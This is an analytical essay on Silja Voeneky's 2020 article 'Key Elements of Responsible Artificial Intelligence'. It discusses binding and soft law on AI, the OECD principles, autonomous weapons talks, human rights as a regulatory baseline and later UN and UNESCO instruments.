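# Silja Voeneky's "Key Elements of Responsible Artificial Intelligence"

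## The article and its starting points

*Key Elements of Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2020) is a journal article by Silja Voeneky (also spelled Vöneky) about how far, and on what basis, law should regulate artificial intelligence. Voeneky teaches public international law and comparative law at the University of Freiburg and is a former member of the German Ethics Council, according to her biography in *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*. She came to AI from work on the governance of biotechnology and the governance of existential risks (dangers to humanity's survival), which she studied as a fellow at Harvard Law School in 2015 and 2016.

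Voeneky asks whether it is possible to identify key elements of responsible AI. She first surveys the binding rules that already apply to AI and finds gaps in them. She then examines the 2019 AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, and judges the principles too weak. Finally, she argues that states should base their AI rules on their existing human rights obligations.

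### Three versions, two subtitles

The journal article appeared in *Ordnung der Wissenschaft*, issue 1/2020, pages 9 to 21, with the subtitle "Disruptive Technologies, Dynamic Law". Two working papers with the same main title came out in a Freiburg series in December 2019 and May 2020. Their subtitles have "Human Rights" instead of "Dynamic Law".

In the December paper, Voeneky announced the journal article as forthcoming, and the two texts are similar. The May paper is longer, with added passages on COVID-19, the meaning of accountability and the law of armed conflict. In it, she also says that AI does not call for new human rights, a question she leaves open in the journal article.

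The change of subtitle probably doesn't reflect a change in Voeneky's views. The University of Freiburg's *Podcasts and Presentations* page lists two talks from September 2019, in Beijing and Seoul, that already used the words "Disruptive Technologies, Dynamic Law", and the title of the Seoul talk also included "Human Rights".

It is harder to say what "dynamic law" means, because Voeneky never defines it. In the body of the article she applies the word "dynamic" to law only once, when she criticizes German road traffic law. That law permits automated driving functions if drivers use them for their intended purpose, but the manufacturer decides what that purpose is. Voeneky calls this a dynamic reference to a company's own standard and finds it too vague for a legal rule. So the "dynamic law" in her subtitle is presumably not law whose content companies decide as they go.

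A more natural reading is law that legislators revise as a technology changes and people learn more about its risks. The text gives this reading some support. Voeneky counters the common claim that regulation must lag behind fast-moving technology by pointing out that states amended two United Nations vehicle regulations in 2017 and 2018 to accommodate automated steering and braking. In her view, the speed of lawmaking depends mostly on political will. She worked out a procedure for regular revision only later, in a 2022 scheme with the mathematician Thorsten Schmidt.

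### The key elements, reconstructed

The title promises key elements, but Voeneky doesn't number them or collect them in one place. She calls the paper a starting point for discussing them. Any list is therefore a reconstruction, and a reasonable one has five entries:

- Human rights are the baseline, and other ethical principles count so far as they are compatible with them.
- Regulators assess risk, weighing how probable a harm is and how severe it would be.
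- People keep control of decisions where human rights or human dignity are at serious risk.
- States carry responsibility for protecting people from harm by AI, and cannot leave the matter to companies.
- Lawmakers can revise the rules as the technology changes.

The text supports some of these entries better than others. Voeneky gives human rights a whole part of the article, while revision has little support beyond the subtitle and the vehicle regulations.

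### Hard law and soft law

Voeneky's whole argument depends on the distinction between hard law, which is legally binding, and rules that are not. Hard law includes treaties, EU regulations and national statutes. Voeneky's main example is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to the many AI systems that process personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made by a machine alone if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similar way. They can go to court if a company or public authority violates their right.

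International soft law consists of rules that states or international organisations have agreed on without making them legally binding. The OECD's AI principles, which forty-three states had adopted when Voeneky wrote, are an example. A government that disregards them may face criticism but breaks no legal obligation.

Voeneky defines soft law more narrowly than people usually do. Her definition covers only non-binding rules from bodies that could, in principle, have made binding international law instead. It excludes technology companies' published AI principles and recommendations from campaign groups. Excluding company principles matters because much of what people call AI governance has come from companies.

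A rule can also be binding without being precise. The German rule on automated driving is hard law, but Voeneky finds it vague.

### AI as a tool

Voeneky starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's claim that AI systems are tools and that people should treat them as tools. She grants that they are unusual tools, because they serve many purposes, imitate and replace people in intelligent activities, and change their users' behaviour, sometimes in ways nobody intended. But in her view the technology itself is neither good nor bad, and as long as people develop, sell and use it, they can and must decide on the rules for it. She adds that no state or company can settle those rules alone, because the effects of AI cross borders.

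There are really two claims here, one about what AI is and one about how people ought to regard it. The descriptive claim is the more exposed of the two. Voeneky herself allows that an AI system might in principle become as autonomous as a person, and replies that it would still lack human vulnerability and mortality. She doesn't explain why these are the features that matter. (One possible reason is that human rights protect beings who can suffer and die.)

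But her conclusion about governance can hold without the descriptive claim. It requires only that people still control whether and how AI systems get built and used, a condition she makes explicit with "as long as". A legislature can still forbid a company to sell a system that plans and acts by itself for days, even if such a system is an odd sort of tool.

### The risks, and how to sort them

The first risk Voeneky lists is opacity. Deep learning trains large networks of simple computing units to find patterns in examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, so even experts find it hard to say how a system reached a given output. Voeneky agrees with researchers who propose studying such "black box" systems as biologists study animals, by observing their behavior in real settings. This approach is practical for regulators because nobody has to understand the inside of the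 system first.

The next risk is bias, since a system that learns from text written by people can pick up their stereotypes about health, gender or race. Voeneky thinks this is hard to avoid. She also reports the opposite view, that bias may be easier to reduce in machines than in people, and does not choose between the two. Criminals can misuse AI, for fraud for example. Governments and companies that control the technology can gain power over large numbers of people, including over how they vote. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described this danger as early as 1954. AI can also have unforeseen consequences, good or bad.

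Voeneky demands a "human in the loop" because humans could lose oversight of AI systems. A judge, not an AI system, should decide a person's fate, and a combatant should decide whether to use lethal force. She argues that states have to require this, at least where there is a serious risk to human rights or human dignity, because she doesn't expect it to happen by itself.

Lawmakers could decide which AI systems need strict rules by sorting them by capability. Narrow AI handles one kind of task, such as recognising faces, while artificial general intelligence (AGI) would handle the full range of intellectual tasks. Voeneky accepts this distinction as a possible starting point but prefers to sort systems by the harm they could do to particular rights, namely the rights to life, health, privacy, protection against discrimination and participation in elections. The two methods can give very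 different results. A simple, narrow program that ranks job applicants can discriminate against thousands of people, while a far more capable system that suggests recipes may threaten no one's rights.

Voeneky's method is difficult to apply to multipurpose tools, because effects on rights depend on use. The same general model can suggest recipes and rank applicants. A regulator applying her categories must therefore either assess each use or judge the model by its worst plausible use, and she doesn't say which.

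Voeneky compares her approach with that of Germany's Data Ethics Commission. The federal government set up this advisory body in July 2018, with members from science, politics and industry as well as privacy and consumer advocates, according to the Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information. In its 2019 opinion, the commission proposed five levels of "criticality", based on how likely a system is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. Systems at the lowest level would need no special measures. Operators of second-level systems might have to publish a risk assessment, and third-level systems might need approval before use. Supervisors might continuously monitor fourth-level systems through a live interface, and lawmakers would ban fifth-level systems in whole or in part.

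Voeneky calls this similar to her own approach but less based on the risk of human rights violations. The difference looks small, because the first factor the Commission lists for determining severity is the legally protected rights and interests at stake, with privacy, life and physical integrity, and non-discrimination as its examples. But the Commission also counts harm to society as a whole, beyond the sum of the harms to individuals, which a list of individual rights captures less easily.

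### At least as good as a human expert

The two differ more clearly over how well an AI system must perform. Voeneky proposes, as a hypothesis, that a system that serves people must be "at least as good as a human being / human expert". The human in this comparison is whoever is normally allowed to do the job, so a system that diagnoses illness has to match a qualified doctor, not just outperform an untrained person or an older program.

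According to Voeneky, the Data Ethics Commission holds that there is an ethical obligation to use an AI system if it performs a task better than a human, unless using it would do disproportionate damage to other goods, such as human well-being.

Suppose a diagnostic system finds 95 of every 100 tumours where a good radiologist finds 90, but the company behind it sells the patients' data. Under the Commission's approach, the better detection rate creates a presumption that the hospital should use the system, which the damage to privacy may then rebut. In the May 2020 version, Voeneky says her standard takes such side effects into account from the outset. The sale of data therefore counts in judging whether the system is as good as the radiologist, and the system may fail that test despite finding more tumours.

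In that case both approaches could lead the hospital to refuse. They disagree when the system is better and has no serious side effects. The Commission would then say that the hospital ought to use it, whereas Voeneky's threshold only permits its use.

She gives little argument for stopping there. An obvious objection is that if the system finds five more tumours in every hundred, leaving the hospital free to ignore it harms patients. Her own view that states must protect life could even support a duty to use the better system, at least in public hospitals, but she doesn't discuss this.

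The threshold also joins "human being" and "human expert" with a slash, although the two set very different standards, and Voeneky doesn't say whether the expert is an average one or the best available. Some AI systems do work that no person ever did, such as ranking billions of posts for individual readers, so there is no human performance to compare them with.

Voeneky considers her threshold higher than the computer scientist Stuart Russell's threshold for "beneficial machines". These are machines whose actions people can expect to achieve human objectives rather than the machines' own. Her reason is presumably that a machine can serve the right objective and still do the job worse than a competent person.

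### Superintelligence

Voeneky considers it uncertain whether AGI or anything beyond it will arrive within our lifetime. But she finds it not implausible that smarter systems could more easily make themselves even smarter, and she is convinced that superintelligent AI, if it is possible at all, would be a significant risk for humanity. She therefore argues that lawmakers must not neglect even a "fast take-off", in which an AGI system rapidly improves itself into a superintelligence. In her view, they should treat it like any other event with a low probability and a very large impact, with measures in proportion to the risk.

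In May 2020 Voeneky added the pandemic as a reason, writing that COVID-19 had shown that governments need national and international bodies that can deal with worst cases before they happen. This is a fair argument for preparedness in general, but it doesn't show how likely superintelligence is. Pandemics had also happened many times before, so health authorities had a record to plan from, which AI regulators lack.

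Voeneky treated AI self-improvement as a remote scenario, and that low probability is the part of her account that has aged most. By late 2026 AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, as Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* AI also writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, so self-improvement has begun in a partial, human-supervised form.

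## Where binding law and the OECD principles fall short

Voeneky became more confident that the speed of lawmaking depends mostly on political will. In the journal article, she presents this view as more convincing than the view that regulation must lag behind technology. In the May 2020 version, she calls it a result and adds that states with a strong interest in regulating can agree on new norms "at a great speed", even internationally. She uses the same examples in both versions, so her added confidence doesn't come from new evidence.

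### How fast law can move

Voeneky's main examples are about cars, apart from the GDPR, which limits decisions that machines make alone, and EU rules on medical devices. The 1958 Agreement is a UN treaty under which states recognise each other's approvals of vehicles and parts, and it has a long series of technical regulations. States amended two of these in 2017 and 2018, Regulation 79 on steering and Regulation 13-H on passenger car brakes.

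The amended steering rules define six kinds of automatic steering. The simplest helps the driver park at speeds of up to 10 km/h. A more advanced one keeps the car in its lane for long periods without further commands. The most advanced identifies when a manoeuvre such as a lane change is possible and completes it. The braking rules cover systems that use on-board information to slow the car, whether or not the driver does anything.

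In 2017, the German parliament amended the Road Traffic Act to allow highly and fully automated driving functions, without waiting for the report of the federal ethics commission on automated driving. Voeneky criticises the central provision, § 1a, for letting the manufacturer decide a system's "intended purpose". She thinks this conflicts with *Rechtsklarheit*, the principle that legal rules must be clear and understandable.

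If one company describes its system as intended for motorways and another describes a similar system as intended for all main roads, using the system on a country road is lawful in one car and unlawful in the other. Drivers cannot tell which from the statute. The legislature said in its explanatory notes that the system description must be unmistakable about the equipment and the degree of automation, but Voeneky still finds the rule too vague. Even with a clear description, the company would still decide where drivers may use the system.

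The German approach has some merit. Manufacturers know best what their systems can handle, and a parliament that wrote road types and speeds into the statute might have to amend it for every new model. Companies' discretion is also limited, since another paragraph of § 1a refers to the UN regulations. But the delegation makes the German law weaker evidence that a parliament can legislate quickly. Parliament could probably act quickly in part because it left companies to decide the hard question of where and when a system is suitable for use.

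One timely law refutes the claim that regulation *must* lag behind technology, but not the claim that it *usually* does. Refuting that would take a survey of many technologies, including ones that lawmakers ignored for years. Cars are also a favourable example, because states already had a treaty, a standing forum and a set of regulations to amend before AI came along, and they had nothing comparable for chatbots.

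### The 2026 driving rules

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must have audited safety management systems and show through simulation, track tests and road trials that their driving system poses no unreasonable risk. After launch, they must keep monitoring and reporting its performance. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, which is close to the threshold Voeneky proposed for AI in general.

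The forum also amended roughly 90 regulations so that they still apply to vehicles without traditional driver controls. A Council of the EU document listed Regulations 79 and 13-H among those the forum might change at that session, so states were probably revising Voeneky's two examples again. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation, described the new rules as the beginning of a framework that will need further refinement. This fits the reading of "dynamic law" as law that lawmakers keep revising.

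Companies still do much of the work under these rules. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Sidley, describes a "safety case" approach, which requires a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough for the market. But states have set the standard that this argument must meet, whereas § 1a makes the legality of driving depend on a purpose that the manufacturer defines.

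The draft rules took roughly ten years to finalise, according to Sidley. François Guichard, the secretary of the UN working party responsible, also spoke of a decade in Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). The technology was slow as well. Guichard added that early predictions of widespread automated driving had failed to come true over the same period.

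The Star's *UN* (2024) reported Guichard as saying that settling the rules first was normal in motoring, and that regulations for electric vehicles had been ready before those vehicles reached the market. He was describing his own institution's record, and driverless cars followed this order less closely. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that they were already on the road in a growing number of cities, under differing national approaches, when the forum adopted the global rules.

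That decade casts some doubt on Voeneky's claim about political will. By the end, Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States all supported the regulation. Manufacturers also had a reason to want it, because they feared that a car developed for one market could be shut out of others. Political will may have been weaker in the early years, but it seems at least as likely that some rules take a long time to work out even when nearly everyone wants them.

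The legal effect also varies. The FIA counted two new regulations, one of which is a global technical regulation under a separate 1998 agreement. States that vote for such a regulation must put it through their own rule-making procedure, but they don't have to adopt it. Having two instruments may explain why reports disagree about the starting date. UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, while an AI-generated summary in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave January 2027.

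### Autonomous weapons

Voeneky thinks states want economic growth and national security most, so they fail to agree on rules they see as limiting either. Her main example is autonomous weapons, which can attack targets without a person deciding on each attack.

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. They set up a group of governmental experts in 2016, but by 2019 the group had affirmed only non-binding guiding principles. One of these principles is that humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability can't be transferred to machines.

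Austria wanted a new treaty with a prohibition. Russia and the United States stressed the advantages of the weapons. Russia argued that they could make fewer errors than a human operator, and the United States argued that they could reduce civilian casualties. Germany and France took a middle position, opposing a treaty but favouring a non-binding code of conduct. France also insisted on a central role for human command.

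The states also disagreed about what human control means. Russia proposed that "a human operator or the upper-level control system" should be able to intervene and, if necessary, deactivate the weapon. Voeneky points out that the upper-level system might be another AI system. She is right about the wording, because the "or" means a weapon could meet Russia's condition with no human involved.

In the May 2020 version, Voeneky adds that the general rules of the law of armed conflict already limit autonomous weapons. A state may not use one that causes unnecessary suffering, for instance because it proves unreliable in practice. She also argues that if autonomous weapons replace soldiers, the state should be responsible for every violation the weapons cause. She bases this on an analogy with the Hague Convention of 1907 and a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which make a state responsible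 for all acts of the members of its armed forces, even if a soldier acted without orders.

The analogy matters most when nobody intended the unlawful attack. If a commander deliberately aims a weapon at civilians, the state is already responsible for the commander's act. If a weapon attacks civilians because of an unforeseen fault, a state could argue that no member of its forces did anything wrong. Under Voeneky's interpretation, it would still owe compensation. She also wants the combatants and heads of state who order the use of such weapons to be personally responsible, but a war crimes conviction is harder to obtain. Her example is an official who knows that the weapons kill unlawfully and orders their use anyway. Both forms of responsibility apply after the harm, so they don't replace an agreement on which weapons states may use.

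States still had no such agreement in November 2026. Austria, Brazil and five other states had proposed negotiating a rulebook, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the conference in Geneva agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and urged states to start work the following Monday, according to KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

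*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text got weaker over the week. A clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol. At about two o'clock on the final night, the draft still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they were gone. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that criticised the outcome, so he is not a neutral observer, but ABC News reports the same final result.

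This outcome supports Voeneky in one respect. States had been discussing the subject for more than a decade, and in Geneva they were arguing about whether to have binding rules at all, so more time would not obviously have helped. Brazil's ambassador, however, blamed slow diplomacy, saying that technology moves faster.

But many governments did have the will to regulate autonomous weapons. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That support wasn't enough, because the convention works by consensus and any single state can block a decision. It would be more accurate for Voeneky to say that regulation depends on the will of the states that can block it.

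The consensus rule can't be the whole explanation, because states also need consensus to establish a global technical regulation under the 1998 agreement, and they reached it for driverless cars. They probably succeeded there because no major power saw those rules as a threat to its security, as Voeneky's account would predict. Supporters of a weapons treaty could still conclude one elsewhere, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997, but it wouldn't bind Russia or the United States unless they joined.

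### Gaps in binding law and the example of biotechnology

Voeneky concludes that binding law covers parts of AI but leaves large gaps, some of them within laws that already apply. For example, it is unclear whether the GDPR's categories of health data and biometric data cover all the data collected by consumer devices that record brain activity. The GDPR also relaxes the need for consent for research, and Voeneky doubts that private companies should be able to rely on this exemption for brain data.

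The larger gap was that no general international treaty on AI existed. The EU has since passed its AI Act, but that is a regional law. Voeneky contrasts this with biotechnology, another fast-moving field, where states have concluded several treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention dates from the early 1970s, the Cartagena Protocol covers the risks of genetically modified organisms, and a supplementary protocol covers liability for damage from them.

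The comparison is evidence that states can make binding rules for a disruptive technology, but weaker evidence that they do so well or quickly. Voeneky notes that the Biological Weapons Convention doesn't limit research for peaceful purposes, and so gives too little protection against misuse of that research. The liability protocol took more than seven years to enter into force, from October 2010 to March 2018. AI may also be harder to cover with one treaty because the same system can serve many purposes.

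### The OECD Recommendation

Without a treaty, the most general rules that states had agreed on were the OECD's AI principles, which Voeneky calls the first universal international soft law on AI. The OECD adopted them in May 2019 as a Recommendation with five principles:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- human-centred values and fairness
- transparency and explainability
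- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

The OECD principles address "AI actors", meaning the organisations and individuals who play an active part in the life of an AI system, including those who operate it.

Voeneky sees advantages in this kind of soft law. It can be quick to produce. The OECD's expert group started work in 2018, and the Recommendation was ready the next year. State officials and technical experts can draft soft law together. It can also show what governments already agree on, and it may gain some normative force over time even though nobody can enforce it as a treaty.

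Voeneky first criticizes the wording of the OECD principles as too soft. They say that AI actors should have safeguards, such as a capacity for human decisions, that are "appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of the art". A company could defend almost any safeguard under that wording. She finds slightly more substance in the transparency principle, which says that people should get enough information to challenge a decision that harms them.

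The OECD principle on safety tells AI actors to apply "a systematic risk management approach" to problems that include bias. Voeneky considers this too little to ask of companies, because discrimination is a central risk of AI. Her objection makes sense, since a company could arguably meet this standard by measuring the bias in its hiring software, recording it as a known risk and selling the product anyway, without helping the rejected applicants.

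The Recommendation says that AI actors should be accountable for the proper functioning of their systems, according to their roles and the context, but it doesn't mention legal liability. Writing in May 2020, Voeneky supports her criticism of this omission with the history of the word. "Accountability" comes from giving an account, so in her view it means a duty to report, mainly for individuals, and doesn't set any standard for what they must achieve.

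This is the weakest part of her criticism. The origin of a word doesn't settle its legal meaning, and the GDPR uses "accountability" for a company's responsibility to comply with data protection rules and to be able to show that it does. The Recommendation also couldn't have made anyone liable, because it isn't binding. But it could still have used more precise language and called on governments to pass liability laws.

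Voeneky also doubts the Recommendation's legitimacy, meaning whether reasons beyond its official status justify it, partly because of how the OECD prepared it. The expert group had 50 members from governments, universities, civil society and companies including IBM, Microsoft, Google and Facebook. She finds it unclear how experts qualified for the group, and argues that many AI experts can't give fully independent advice because they work for AI companies or have close ties to them.

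Voeneky proposes three separate groups: experts without financial links to companies, company experts, and civil society members. Each would write its own recommendations, and governments would compare them and choose or combine the most convincing ones. Governments could then see where the companies' advice differs from everyone else's, which a single compromise text hides. But someone would still have to choose the members, and Voeneky herself says independent experts are hard to find. Three drafts would presumably also take longer than one. And she doesn't identify any passage that companies weakened, so she shows only a risk of influence.

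Her other complaint about legitimacy is that none of the Recommendation's five points for governments stresses their duty to protect human rights. The points are to invest in AI research, foster a digital ecosystem, create a supportive policy environment, prepare workers, and cooperate internationally. Voeneky fears that this omission could weaken the duty itself. A non-binding text can't cancel a treaty obligation, but governments might point to the principles as proof that they have done enough. She still accepts soft law in principle, since she herself proposes a non-binding UN declaration.

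The OECD revised the Recommendation in May 2024. By then it had 47 adherents, including the EU, compared with the 43 states Voeneky reported. Under the revised text, people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down AI systems that risk causing undue harm. The text also covers misinformation and environmental sustainability, and it lists harmful bias and threats to human rights among the risks that AI actors should manage.

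These changes address some of her criticism, but the principles still only require AI actors to act in ways that suit their roles and the context, and the accountability principle still does not cover liability. The points for governments still deal with investment, policy environments, skills and cooperation, so her complaint about states' own duties also applies to the new version.

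## Human rights as the baseline for AI rules

Voeneky had already made most of her case for basing AI rules on binding human rights in *Human Rights and Legitimate Governance of Existential and Global Catastrophic Risks* (Voeneky 2018), which discussed dangers from science and technology that could kill everyone or most people. She wrote that the debate about these dangers had so far left human rights law aside.

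That origin is a little surprising, because individual rights fit human extinction worse than they fit most other harms. They fit a biased hiring program much better, so the argument may be stronger for everyday AI than for the subject Voeneky first applied it to.

### Legitimacy and the choice of human rights

Voeneky starts from legitimacy, which means that there are good reasons for a rule beyond its legal status, whether or not people accept it. In *Human Rights, Democracy, and Legitimacy in a World of Disorder*, the book that contains the 2018 chapter, Voeneky and Neuman note that one can treat legitimacy as all-or-nothing or as a matter of degree. On the second view, the OECD principles could be partly legitimate despite the faults Voeneky finds in them.

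Voeneky takes her test for what counts as a good reason from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who asked whether views are coherent, consistent and relevant. He also held that no standard of rationality is free of values. More than one ethical theory passes this test. Under a human rights approach, some acts are wrong even if they produce the best overall result. Under utilitarianism, people should choose the act that will most probably maximise benefits. Voeneky thinks nobody can show that one theory is better than the others in general, so she asks which one suits AI.

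Voeneky gives four reasons for choosing human rights as the baseline: they are already part of international law; they bind many states, and some bind all states; courts and other institutions can enforce them; and they specify the values at stake, such as life, health, privacy, non-discrimination and freedom of research. She considers the GDPR legitimate in substance, for example, because it is consistent with the right to data protection in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which the European Court of Justice and the German Constitutional Court can apply.

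Three of these four reasons are about legal status, which is odd in an argument that legality isn't enough. The best reply is that several theories are morally reasonable, and legal status is only a reason to choose the one among them that states have already accepted. But a utilitarian could then agree with Voeneky, on the grounds that binding rights enforced by courts produce better results than an open-ended calculation by each government. Her argument gives regulators a reason to start from human rights without showing that utilitarianism is wrong.

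### Who is bound, and by which courts

The main treaty Voeneky relies on is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has more than 170 parties, including the United States. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it and so is not fully bound by it, which leaves a large gap in a proposal for global AI rules.

Other international law partly closes this gap. Customary international law, which binds states without a treaty, protects the right to life. China has also ratified the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, which covers health and the freedom needed for scientific research. The United States has only signed it. Both countries are parties to the convention against racial discrimination, which matters for biased AI systems. Still, the two leading AI powers share fewer treaty obligations than one would expect from the figure of 170.

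The claim about courts is true mainly in Europe, where the European Court of Human Rights issues binding judgments. The committee that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights can examine complaints against some states, but its findings don't bind them in the same way. When the United States ratified the covenant, it declared that people could not rely on its main provisions directly in American courts.

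### Risk and proportionality

Voeneky rejects utilitarianism as the primary standard because nobody can quantify the risks or benefits of AI in many cases. For example, nobody can say how often criminals will misuse a system or what basic research will be worth.

Voeneky still wants regulators to assess risk, but within human rights law. Freedom of research is itself a human right, which she derives from the covenant's freedoms of thought and expression. States may limit it to protect life, health, privacy or equality, as long as the limit is proportionate. How strict the limit may be depends on the probability and severity of the harm.

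Suppose a company sells headbands that record the brain's electrical activity to help people sleep. It wants to use all its customers' recordings to train an AI system that recognises emotions. Parliament responds with a law that requires each person's explicit consent for research on identifiable brain recordings.

The law limits freedom of research, but privacy is a legitimate aim, and a consent rule serves it by letting customers who object withhold their recordings. Parliament must then ask whether the law goes further than that aim justifies. Any one recording may be unlikely to leak, but the harm could be serious if, say, an insurer learned of an early neurological disease, and nobody can change their brain the way they change a password. The law slows the company's research and leaves it with less data, but the research can continue, so the law would probably pass this test.

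A ban on all research with brain recordings would probably be disproportionate, since it would also stop studies with consenting epilepsy patients. A consent rule for recordings without names is harder to judge. Whether it is justified depends on how easily someone could work out whose brain each recording came from, and experts may not know. Voeneky says that states should avoid disproportionate measures even when the probability of harm is low or unknown, but parliament couldn't tell from this principle alone when a measure becomes disproportionate.

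Voeneky criticises EU product law for the same reason. A new medicine needs a permit before anyone can sell it, while certain high-risk medical devices go through a less demanding consultation. She finds this difference unconvincing where a device, such as new neurotechnology, is as dangerous to health as a drug.

Voeneky cites the philosopher Robert Nozick to show that a theory of rights can cover risks as well as harms that are certain to occur. On this view, a duty not to harm people extends to a duty not to increase their risk of harm. But almost everything people do, including driving to work, slightly raises someone's risk, so the duty needs a threshold, which has to come from proportionality.

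This raises the same problem that Voeneky sees in utilitarianism. In the headband case, parliament needed to estimate the probability of a leak, the damage it would do and the harm to research. If nobody can make such estimates, proportionality is hard to apply too. She partly concedes this when she asks for a risk-benefit assessment "as far as this is possible and rational", and the scheme she later devised with Schmidt relies on experts' estimates of each product's risk.

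I think her best reply is that proportionality can work with rougher estimates. Parliament starts from a list of rights, asks whether a milder rule would do nearly as well, and makes whoever wants to limit a right explain why. It doesn't have to add up every benefit and harm to everyone. But utilitarians can also use rough estimates, so the difference is one of degree.

Voeneky could have made a stronger objection to utilitarianism, which is that it can justify discrimination when enough other people benefit. A hiring program might save thousands of employers money while unfairly rejecting a few hundred disabled applicants, and a large enough total saving could outweigh the applicants' loss. Human rights law doesn't let a state excuse discrimination simply because many other people gain a little from it. This objection holds even if all the gains and losses are known. Voeneky mentions that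 rights-based theories restrict the pursuit of the best overall outcome, but she doesn't use the point against utilitarianism.

### Companies and the duty to protect

Human rights treaties bind states, but companies build most AI systems. Voeneky therefore relies on the duty to protect, which requires states to take appropriate measures, including laws, to shield people's lives and health from harm by others. States have wide discretion over these measures, but they must not choose ineffective ones. A government that knowingly let a company sell a diagnostic system that missed most tumours might therefore violate patients' rights, even though it did not build the system.

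The covenant requires the law to protect the right to life, and the European Court of Human Rights has confirmed a duty to protect life in several decisions. But in 2017 the United States told the covenant's monitoring committee that this provision does not require states to protect people against private interference. Voeneky reports the American position in a footnote and doesn't answer it, although many of the leading AI companies are American.

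Still, the committee kept the duty in its 2018 commentary on the right to life. The commentary carries weight but isn't binding. European states can also meet their own duty by regulating American companies that sell in Europe. The argument would help people in the United States less, since they would depend on what their own legislatures chose to do.

The legal researcher Mauricio Figueroa (2025) makes a broader objection to this kind of argument, without naming Voeneky. *The Drawbacks of International Law in Governing Artificial Intelligence* argues that international law puts the burden on states and overlooks corporate power. Some technology companies have more resources than the countries they operate in. A company may have workers label its data in one country, test its system in another and sell it in many more. Governments in poorer countries often lack the expertise to supervise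 any of this.

The duty to protect answers part of this objection, because states must regulate companies and so can't excuse themselves by saying that only the company did harm. But a small regulator may still have too few engineers to do this. Figueroa also complains that data protection statutes mostly give people individual rights, when collective rights would deal better with practices such as the mass copying of data from websites. The same complaint could be made about Voeneky's approach. Figueroa concludes that public international law will be only part of the solution. Voeneky might accept that, since she calls human rights a starting point.

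She adds that people should have procedural rights to take part in decisions about AI that affect them. This is the least developed part of the argument. She doesn't say whether taking part means a vote, a hearing or a seat on a committee, or whether these rights apply inside companies, and she acknowledges that the details still need work.

### Individuals, humanity and the next 70 years

Voeneky concedes that human rights law protects individuals, not humanity as such. The one exception she cites is a non-binding 1990 declaration by the Organization of the Islamic Conference. She replies that humanity consists of individuals. Someone born today can expect to live more than 70 years in many countries, and human rights law protects them throughout their life. States should therefore consider their duties over a 70-year period, even if future generations have no rights yet.

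This is a clever way to derive a long time horizon from existing law. Later births extend the horizon, to about 2100 for children born in 2030. Seventy years is a rough figure, since many of today's children will live much longer, and Voeneky presumably doesn't mean that states with lower life expectancy may plan less far ahead.

If an AI disaster killed everyone in 2060, Voeneky's human rights approach would count the deaths of everyone then alive, but not the loss of all the generations that would have followed. People who think this loss is the main reason to prevent extinction will find her account incomplete. The gap may not matter much in practice, because the deaths of billions of people would already justify very strong precautions. It matters more for slow harms that would appear only after a century.

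### The proposed declaration

Voeneky doesn't think existing rights are specific enough to govern AI. She proposes that states negotiate a declaration on "AI Ethics and Human Rights" at the UN or UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. Her model is UNESCO's 2005 declaration on bioethics and human rights.

The declaration's drafters would first identify the areas of AI research, development and use that seriously threaten core human rights. They would then write rules for particular sectors. Voeneky gives the protection of brain data as an example. The declaration would also include principles of AI ethics such as fairness, transparency, explainability and accountability, provided that these principles are consistent with human rights and make those rights more specific. For example, a court could use the principle of explainability to work out what a fair hearing requires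 when a public authority relies on an AI system.

The proposed declaration would not be binding, but it would interpret human rights obligations that states already have. A government that ignored the declaration would still have to respect those rights.

In May 2020, Voeneky also rejected the idea of a new Magna Carta for the digital age. Germany's Data Ethics Commission had argued for a right to digital self-determination. She objected that companies might claim such a new right and use it to weaken the rights of natural persons, especially if it included a right to exploit data.

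Drafters could create a new right and still avoid that problem by limiting it to natural persons. Relying on existing rights doesn't avoid it, because companies can already claim some of them, including freedom of expression under the European Convention on Human Rights. A more practical advantage of her position is that states can apply existing rights without first agreeing on a new one.

### What states have adopted since

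States have since adopted several texts that resemble the proposal. The closest is UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021). UNESCO also adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology (devices that interact with the nervous system) in November 2025. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024.

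| Voeneky's proposal | UNESCO on AI | UNESCO on neurotechnology | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on human rights law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Non-binding | Yes | Yes | No, it is a treaty |
| From a worldwide body | Yes | Yes | No, but open to states elsewhere |
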